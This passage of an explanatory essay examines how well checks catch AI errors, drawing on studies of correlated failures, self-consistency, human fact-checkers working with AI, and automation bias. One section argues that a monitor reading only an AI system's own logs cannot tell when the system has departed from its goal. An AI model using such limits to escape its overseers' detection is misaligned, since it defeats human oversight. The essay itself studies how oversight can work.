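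- probability that both miss: *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, each check's score has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both checks miss, minus *p*². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

| Correlation *r* | Errors that both miss | Share of the first lawyer's misses that the second also misses |
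|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The lawyers' misses can correlate even if the lawyers never talk to each other. Suppose half of the errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each lawyer misses 40% of the rest. Each then misses 20% of all errors. If they work separately, both miss the same 16% of the harder half, which is 8% of all errors, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation is 0.25, and it comes entirely from some errors being harder to see than others.

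In the worst case, a fifth of the errors are invented decisions that no reader can recognise from the page, and both lawyers catch everything else. Then *r* is 1, and ten more readers would add nothing. Suppose the second lawyer is replaced by a trainee who only looks up citations and misses three in ten of the invented decisions. On his own he would miss 86% of all errors. But together with the first lawyer he reduces the missed errors from 20% to 6%, because he catches errors that she cannot see, so a firm that chose its second checker by individual accuracy would choose the wrong person.

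Engineers who assess the risk of accidents at nuclear plants have worked with this problem for decades. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human reliability gives formulas for how likely a person is to fail at a task when the person before has already failed at a related one. The analyst first judges how closely the two tasks depend on each other, on a scale of five levels. Let *N* be the second person's error rate when working alone. For a second checker with an error rate of 1%, the formulas give:

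| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the second checker fails after the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

If both checkers have the same error rate, these formulas are equivalent to the joint-miss formula with correlations of 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. A correlation of 1/20 makes the second checker six times as likely to miss what the first has missed as she would be if the checks were independent. The more reliable she is alone, the larger the proportional effect of a small correlation. Because the analyst chooses the level of dependence, the table cannot show how dependent any real pair of people is. Measuring that takes experiments on double-checking.

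### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having separate teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, several versions run on the same input, and the system accepts the majority answer. If the versions failed independently and each failed once in a thousand runs, two particular versions would fail together only once in a million runs. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected itself when their outputs differed too much.

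*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project.

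Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. By a rough calculation, if failures were independent and every program failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, one would have to repeat the whole experiment about 5,000 times to expect a single input on which eight failed. Ganssle, an engineer who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion, which rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

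The researchers had suspected this result, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary cases. The students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts had given them the most trouble. The lawyers' correlation of 0.25 had the same cause.

Most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience, and they all worked on one problem, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is elsewhere. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. A vote among several versions can still outperform a single program when their failures overlap only in part, but the result means that nobody can calculate the benefit by multiplying failure rates. Butler and Finelli add,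 in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot establish independence where lives depend on software, because the failure rates are too low to measure.

The 28th program was essential because researchers in two earlier experiments had treated an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they could not have noticed a mistake that the versions shared. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the method has attracted new interest because language models make extra versions easy to produce. This makes it important to know whether different AI models make the same mistakes.

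### Why a model cannot expose its own consistent errors

The easiest second check is to ask the model again. In a method called *self-consistency*, a developer has the model answer the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. This works well against errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 70% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right about 84% of the time.

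If a model picks the right answer only 30% of the time, the majority answer from five separate attempts is right about 16% of the time. Repetition reinforces whichever answer the model already tends to give. If a limitation period changed from three years to two and the model learned the old rule from thousands of documents, it may answer "three years" on every attempt, and that consistency would look like confidence.

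Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such methods measure a model's internal state, not whether its answer is true. If training has consistently taught the model an error, every sample will contain it. They cite studies in which language models often did worse when asked to correct their own reasoning, and in which apparent improvements vanished once the researchers removed outside feedback.

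Self-checking still has uses. A model that reviews its draft may notice a wrong total or a contradiction between two paragraphs, since the draft contains the evidence. The same model can also carry out an independent check if it looks up the limitation period in the current statute, because the check then no longer depends only on what the model learned in training.

### The need for outside reference information

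*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument for reference information more precise. Suppose a system keeps to its goal in one run and departs from it in another, but everything it records, including its inputs, outputs and logs, is identical in both. A monitor that reads only this record receives the same input each time, so it must give the same verdict, and one of its verdicts will be wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help, because only information from outside the record can distinguish the two runs.

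Their example is a bibliography entry, which, like a court citation, can look the same whether or not the source exists. Li and colleagues report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. They also describe a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error became public only after a university researcher alerted the media.

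The proof rules out only a monitor that is right in every possible case. A monitor might still be right most of the time, for instance because invented citations tend to have unusually generic titles, but somebody has to look up a sample of the citations to find out how often it is right. The proof also applies only where the record does not settle the question. If a memo gives two different dates for the same contract, a reader can tell from the memo alone that something is wrong.

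Even then, the reader of the memo applies the standard that a contract has one date. In this broader sense, every check needs something from outside the system, either a fact to compare the output with or a rule for what counts as correct. A program can do the comparing. Li and colleagues accept that developers can automate routine checks after validating them, but hold that people must authorise the goals and standards the program applies.

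Reference information does not have to be infallible. Knight and Leveson admitted that their 28th program might contain a fault that all the others shared, although they thought it very unlikely. Such a fault would have made their count of shared failures too low, and correcting the count would only have strengthened their conclusion. Reference information is more dangerous when it has the same origin as the output. The certification in *Arbuckle v. Tanner* came from the same AI-assisted process as the transcript it accompanied, although it looked like outside evidence.

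### When checking is as hard as producing

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. A lawyer may need a day to find six relevant decisions, but only minutes to confirm that they exist. Where this difference is large, a supervisor can oversee a system that is far better than she is at the task.

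*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found no easy way to measure whether AI agents can answer real research questions. Automatic scoring works only when someone can reduce success to a number. Reviewers at AI conferences can judge open-ended work, but they disagree a great deal. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

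The researchers therefore gave the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the submissions then graded the results. They had spent months on the same questions, and the agents could not have found their answers online.

Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a change in data, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,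 had similar problems.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers. One type, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, so some faults in research can be found from the paper alone. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

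Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems may judge research better than they produce it, but note that they cannot tell how accurate the AI reviews were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have got both right, and the experiment could not measure how often the AI reviewer rejects sound papers. Testing how well it distinguishes good papers from bad would require both kinds, and experts to say which were which.

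The human reviewers had independent information, but their interests may not have been independent. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have released the reviews so that others can judge. They also concede that two papers are a small sample. The sample is small partly because each paper needed experts in its exact question, who spent days on the review. An agent can produce another paper with far less effort than it takes to find such a reviewer.

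### Which tasks have a cheap check

| Task | Independent check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a source | Look it up | Whether the argument built on the source is sound |
| Writing code | Run it on separately written tests | Behaviour that the tests do not cover |
| Calculating a sum | Recalculate from the original figures | Whether those figures are right |
| Transcribing speech | Listen to the recording | Passages that are hard to hear |
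| Answering an open research question | Ask experts who have worked on it | Whether other experts would agree |
| Predicting what a person will do | None when the decision is due | |
| Weighing one person's interests against another's | None without an agreed standard | |

The first four checks take little time, but they are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. One failed test proves that a program is faulty, but a program that passes a thousand tests may still fail on the next input. The time a check takes also has to be compared with the time the system saves. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but whose output takes an experienced employee fifteen minutes to check.

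Liu and colleagues argue instead that people can verify what an AI system takes from documents, but that no current method can verify the patterns of reasoning it absorbed in training. This seems too strong, because people can discover that code gives the wrong answer without inspecting the reasoning behind it. Their argument works better for advice that has no testable result, such as advice about how much weight a court will give one precedent over another. A lawyer can confirm that both precedents exist but still has no independent way to check the advice.

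The information needed to check a prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, arrives late and is often incomplete. A court system can compare old risk scores with what happened, but only for defendants whom judges released, because nobody can observe what the others would have done.

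## Do people judge AI answers better with independent tools?

People who can consult an outside source judge AI answers more accurately than people who see only the answer. It is less clear that they do better than someone who accepts every answer unread. If an AI system is right 90% of the time and a supervisor with good tools is right 80% of the time, replacing the system's verdicts with hers makes the results worse. People's accuracy also depends heavily on whether they see the AI's verdict while they look at the source.

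### Passages and explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared reading a source with reading an AI's explanation. They hired 80 people through Prolific, a website for study participants, to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game whose players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia.

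One group of 16 people saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search program had found in Wikipedia. A third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT, including its verdict on the claim, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The remaining group read arguments for both verdicts. ChatGPT based its explanations on the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

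| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all the claims, people were right 73% of the time with the passages, 74% with the explanation, and 59% with only the claim. People with the explanation also spent 1.0 minute on each claim instead of 2.5. On these averages, the explanation looks like the better tool.

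But a supervisor's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people with the explanation followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people with no help at all. This is *over-reliance*, following an AI's wrong advice when one would have done better alone. Adding the passages did not solve the problem. People with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, but they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 35% for people with the explanation alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

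The passages alone raised people's accuracy on claims ChatGPT got wrong only from 49% to 54%, a small difference for groups of 16 people who each saw four or five such claims. One reason may be that people and ChatGPT relied on the same search. For about a fifth of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence. ChatGPT's accuracy was 68% on those claims and 80% on the others, and people with the passages also did worse when evidence was missing. A source is less useful for catching an AI's errors when gaps in that source caused them.

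### What to show a fact-checker

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger series of experiments at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, Gemini, had given its users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the reference. The participants came from Prolific and were not selected for fact-checking skill. All of them could search the web in every experiment, so the experiments compare people who did all their own searching with people who also had help from an AI, not people with and without tools.

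The help came from another version of Gemini, which the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict from the rest, about 33 runs on average. The AI's *confidence* was the share of these runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

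This AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual participants without its help judged 75.1% correctly. Its confidence predicted its accuracy well. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

The researchers then formed ten separate groups of about 72 people from the same pool of participants, and spread those who had already taken part evenly across them. One group worked without AI help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The results for three of the groups on the 280 doubtful sentences were:

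| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. A caption in the paper gives the accuracy without AI help as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%. Only 67.3% fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

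Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made little difference (68.7%). Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict together made people much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasons also caused significant over-reliance. People were also less accurate on the AI's errors when they saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, but chance could explain the difference.

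The finding that evidence helps people is not very secure. Its *p*-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a *p*-value that low about 19% of the time. The finding that verdicts mislead people is firmer, with *p* below 0.001 for the full display.

The evidence was also only partly independent. A program had checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word, but the AI had chosen both the search terms and the quotations. The researchers always displayed a run that agreed with the AI's overall verdict, so when that verdict was wrong, participants saw evidence from a run that had reached the wrong conclusion. Even then, they did no worse than people without help, perhaps because much of the evidence was sound and the AI had misread it.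 This might not hold for an AI that leaves out evidence against its verdict. For example, a lawyer could confirm that six passages from her drafting system are genuine and still not know about a seventh decision that overrules the rest.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

A developer can use the AI's confidence to decide which cases people should check. It accepts the AI's verdict where confidence is high and asks people about the rest. Let *s* be the share of cases that go to people, *h* the accuracy of people on those cases, and *a* the accuracy of the AI on the same cases. The improvement over using the AI alone is:

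- gain: *s*(*h* − *a*)

Jain and colleagues sent 14.6% of the sentences (280 of 1,918) to people and took a majority vote among several participants. Without AI help, the vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI on the same sentences. Using the votes raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people had the search results and quotations, the vote was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Both ways of combining people and the AI were more accurate than either alone.

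This kind of routing can correct only the errors the AI is unsure about. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them, more than half, were in the 1,638 sentences that no participant saw in this arrangement. Confidence here means agreement between runs, so these unreviewed errors include any that the model makes every time. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

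The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% does not measure the effect of evidence alone, because the participants who voted with evidence had more practice. The votes without AI help came from the first experiment, while the votes with evidence came from a later one open to everyone who had already taken part. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this practice may have contributed to the participants' high accuracy.

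A further wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered a good deal. Individual participants without AI help now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. On the 280 doubtful sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, and seeing quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% without AI help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full display.

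Participants may have learned to find the same evidence themselves, but the experiments did not test this explanation or include professional fact-checkers. The experiments do show that a firm cannot assume a display that helps new staff will still help them a year later.

### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) set harder questions, gave participants much more time and had them do their own research. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an artificial language.

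Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). For each answer, half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its work.

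After about 16 hours of research each, participants with the suggested questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them were right 74% of the time. Agreeing with GPT-4 every time, without doing any research, would have scored 75%.

The suggestions failed partly because many of them were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first of two waves, people with the suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than people without them. In the second wave, which was smaller and offered $15 for each correct answer, the two groups did not differ significantly.

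Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their independent research, often even when the answer was wrong and the research should have exposed the error. This happened in the wave with the $15 payments too. However, participants moved further towards its right answers than its wrong ones, so they were not following it blindly.

### How research can strengthen an error

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias. Participants expected the AI to be right and seem to have trusted its conclusion more whenever they could confirm any part of its answer.

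A longer version of the paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), also titled *Confirmation bias*, includes a question that shows how this could happen. It asks which of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral is better. The translations differ in only one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. One of GPT-4's suggestions was to check whether the opening words really meant "At the funeral, I". A participant who looked them up could confirm that GPT-4 had translated them correctly, but this would not help her choose, because both options begin with the same words. Evidence favours one answer only if it is more likely to be found when that answer is right than when the other is.

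Many participants also treated the absence of contrary evidence as support. One of them found nothing against a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." How much support this absence provides depends on the search. Let *q* be the probability that the AI's answer is right before the search, and *s* the probability that the search would expose a wrong answer. Suppose that right answers never appear to be contradicted. If the search finds nothing wrong, then:

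- probability that the answer is right: *q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)]

The AI was right 75% of the time, so *q* is 0.75. If a search finds no error, it justifies raising one's confidence in the answer to 94% if it would have exposed four in five wrong answers, but only to 79% if it would have exposed one in five. Someone with no medical training who reads about surgery for twenty minutes is probably doing something closer to the weaker search.

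The formula also shows that growing surer of a wrong answer is not always a bias. An unbiased person who searches and finds nothing against an answer should become a little more confident in it, and sometimes the answer will still be wrong. To establish bias, researchers would have to show that confidence rose more than the searches justified. The participants' comments suggest that it did, but the researchers chose those comments as especially clear examples. Some participants may have reasoned that they couldn't judge the question and that the AI was usually right, which is a sensible way to answer a quiz but doesn't help oversee the AI.

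Ten other people researched the same questions using only web searches, without seeing the AI's answers. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two got only 24 and 28. Seeing the same advice may have pulled everyone's score towards the AI's own, which would have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong. But the group was tiny, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

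### The earlier success and its reanalysis

Recchia's result was disappointing partly because an earlier experiment at Anthropic had gone well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Participants could question the chatbot as much as they liked but could not search the web. On exam questions from many subjects, people alone were right 57% of the time, the best version of the chatbot alone 66%, and people with the chatbot 75%. On questions about 5,000-word stories, with a five-minute limit, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%.

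These results come from only eight people, four for each task. The researchers hired ten but left out the best performer in each group, who beat the chatbot without help, because the experiment was about people who need help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. A real supervisor seldom gets such feedback.

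Bowman and colleagues thought careful questioning had helped. Participants reported asking for individual facts first, checking each possible answer separately and restarting the conversation to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, people did worse when they questioned the chatbot more. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

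Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they could and followed the chatbot on the others. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, she will get about 55% right. If she instead follows a chatbot that is right on 60% of the questions she doesn't know, she will get 76% right without spotting any of its errors. As chatbots come to know everything she knows, this strategy loses its advantage over following the chatbot on every question.

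The reanalysis does not prove that this happened. People probably ask more about harder questions, so longer conversations could be correlated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simple strategy may explain part of the gain.

It also does not explain the gain on the stories, where the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. Participants had the story itself as a source independent of the chatbot. They asked the chatbot for a quotation that answered the question, then found and read that passage in the story. This resembles the evidence display in Jain's experiments, in which an AI also found the relevant text and people made the judgment.

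Recchia and colleagues also tested questioning without any outside source. In their longer paper, 192 people discussed questions in the same four subjects with GPT-3.5, an older model. Participants' accuracy rose from about 56% to about 70%, but the model alone scored 75%. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer to a question that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants caught it in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from its replies. Neither route can correct an error that the model makes consistently.

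### Why the results differ

Results are often mixed in the wider research on people who work with AI. Recchia and colleagues summarise *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect. Combinations tended to lose accuracy in decisions and to do better at creating content. They usually beat both people and AI alone when people were the better of the two, but usually fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

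This last pattern helps explain why Jain's participants improved on the AI and Recchia's did not. Jain and colleagues gave people the cases where the AI was weak, while Recchia and colleagues gave them all the cases, including the 36 where the AI was right. The following table shows how accurate Jain's groups would be if the AI were right more or less often, calculated from their accuracies on the AI's right and wrong verdicts.

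| Share of AI verdicts that are right | AI alone | People with evidence | People with evidence, reasoning and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | 60.5% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| 75% | 75% | 75.5% | 75.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

When the AI is right 60.5% of the time, people with evidence do best. At 75%, GPT-4's accuracy in Recchia's experiment, all three methods are about equal, and at 90% the AI does better alone. Showing people the verdict is rarely the most accurate method. The calculation assumes that people's accuracy on right verdicts and on wrong verdicts doesn't change with the AI's accuracy. But cases where an AI is usually right are probably easier for people too, so the real losses at 90% should be smaller.

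The best-tested of the other differences is whether people see the AI's answer. Si's and Jain's teams each showed some groups a verdict and others only evidence, and in both studies people who saw a verdict with reasons did worse when the AI was wrong. A further step would be to have people commit to a judgement before they see the answer. Recchia's participants gave an initial estimate, but they did so before their research, when most could only guess.

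The difficulty of the questions probably also matters. People can settle many of the claims in a chatbot's answer with an ordinary web page, but they may need to understand several rules and their exceptions to answer a question about the law of evidence. Recchia and colleagues believe this is one reason their participants failed, and they caution that the bias may be weaker where checking is easier or the judges are experts. None of these experiments varied the difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

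There is little evidence on whether expertise helps. Recchia's participants did not do significantly better if they reported legal or medical experience or had worked with artificial languages, but a freelancer with some legal experience has less expertise than a barrister. In Jain's experiments, people were clearly more accurate after practice, but the researchers compared the same pool of people at different times and did not randomly assign who would practise.

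More time alone does not seem to be enough. In Si's study, the correlation between accuracy and the time people took was only about 0.1. In the second wave of Recchia's experiment, participants could research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, but this did not reduce their over-reliance on the full display when its verdict was wrong. Attention and effort may still matter.

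The difference between these experiments that bears most directly on independence is who chose the evidence, but they provide the least information about its effect. A separate search program chose the passages in Si's study, the AI fact-checker chose the quotations in Jain's, and Recchia's participants chose their own sources, some of them with suggestions from the model they were checking. The tasks and participants also differed, so we can't tell which arrangement is best by comparing results across the studies. That would require an experiment in which people judge the same AI answers using evidence from the AI itself, a separate search program, or their own research.

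## Why do people miss errors they could have found?

A lawyer can have the court's database open on her screen and still approve a memo that cites an invented decision. In the experiments on independent tools, confirmation bias was one reason people with a good source at hand missed the AI's errors. A supervisor may also miss errors because she follows the system's advice against the evidence, or looks for problems only where the system has marked them. She may decide that a check is not worth the trouble, or stop expecting errors because she so rarely finds one. She may open the right document without taking it in, or have lost the skill to recognise a mistake.

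### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice. For example, a drafting system marks a clause as void, and a lawyer accepts this although the contract in front of her shows otherwise. An *error of omission* is failing to notice a problem because the system raised no alarm. If the lawyer checks only the citations the system highlights as doubtful, she may miss a false one among the rest.

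The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both in flight simulators in the 1990s. In one experiment, airline pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

A second experiment used students and a simpler simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right and gave them all the information they needed. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice 65% of the time.

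Doctors make the same two kinds of mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, but still fewer than half (45.5%) when it was wrong.

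Those figures overstate the harm of bad advice, because good advice probably raised the first number in each pair. The experiment did not measure how the radiologists performed without advice. The share of wrong suggestions was also far higher than in real clinics, and no patient depended on the answers.

In an eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they found a median of 71% on their own but only 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing prompt can do as much harm as a false one.

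A randomised trial in 2025 tested how wrong advice from a chatbot affects doctors' diagnoses. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference works. Half saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

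Three other doctors graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had seen which version of the advice. Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average loss.

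The training evidently did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the doctors given flawed advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or they may only have missed the benefit of good advice.

A wrong answer in such a trial is not always a sign of bias, since it can be sensible to follow a chatbot that is usually right. People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

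Still, the errors do occur with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart recordings that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and it led to unnecessary treatment in 10%.

### The cost of checking

*Black Box Warning* also quotes Skitka's explanation that such errors happen because automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". If effort is the problem, people should miss more errors when objecting takes more work.

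*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people. Participants saw tables from company reports and a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had supplied the figures themselves to control where the errors were. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the others also had to find the right one in the table and type it in.

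As the researchers had predicted, people who had to supply the right figure objected less often and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though it did not differ in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people less willing to object, but there is no sign that it made them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. A firm that fears invented citations more than unnecessary checks should therefore be concerned if its software requires a written justification for every rejection but none for an approval.

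Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, often without being aware of it, and follow the AI when checking seems too much work.

In one study, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some groups saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall when the answer was wrong.

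People over-relied on the bare answer more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted line made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, where people could trace the route themselves with little trouble, but it reduced over-reliance in the hardest ones. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") did not help, because following the words through a large maze was nearly as tedious as solving the maze. In an exploratory test with 15 people, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

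Higher pay also reduced over-reliance in a study of 114 people, who earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. Beck and colleagues found no such effect, but they offered a bonus only to the most accurate 10% of participants, so people could not know whether extra care on one table would earn them anything. Their task may also have been too hard for effort to make much difference.

A simple formula shows how the weighing works. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is right, *s* the probability that a check would expose a wrong answer, *B* the loss from an error that gets through, and *C* the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if:

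- (1 − *q*) · *s* · *B* > *C*

Suppose the memos are wrong 5% of the time, and the lawyer's check would expose four errors in five and take $50 worth of her time. The check is then worthwhile if an error would cost more than $1,250. If the memos are wrong only 1% of the time, an error has to cost more than $6,250. But the lawyer spends the time, while her client bears most of the loss. If she bears only a tenth of the loss, then at the 5% error rate she will skip the check unless the total loss exceeds $12,500.

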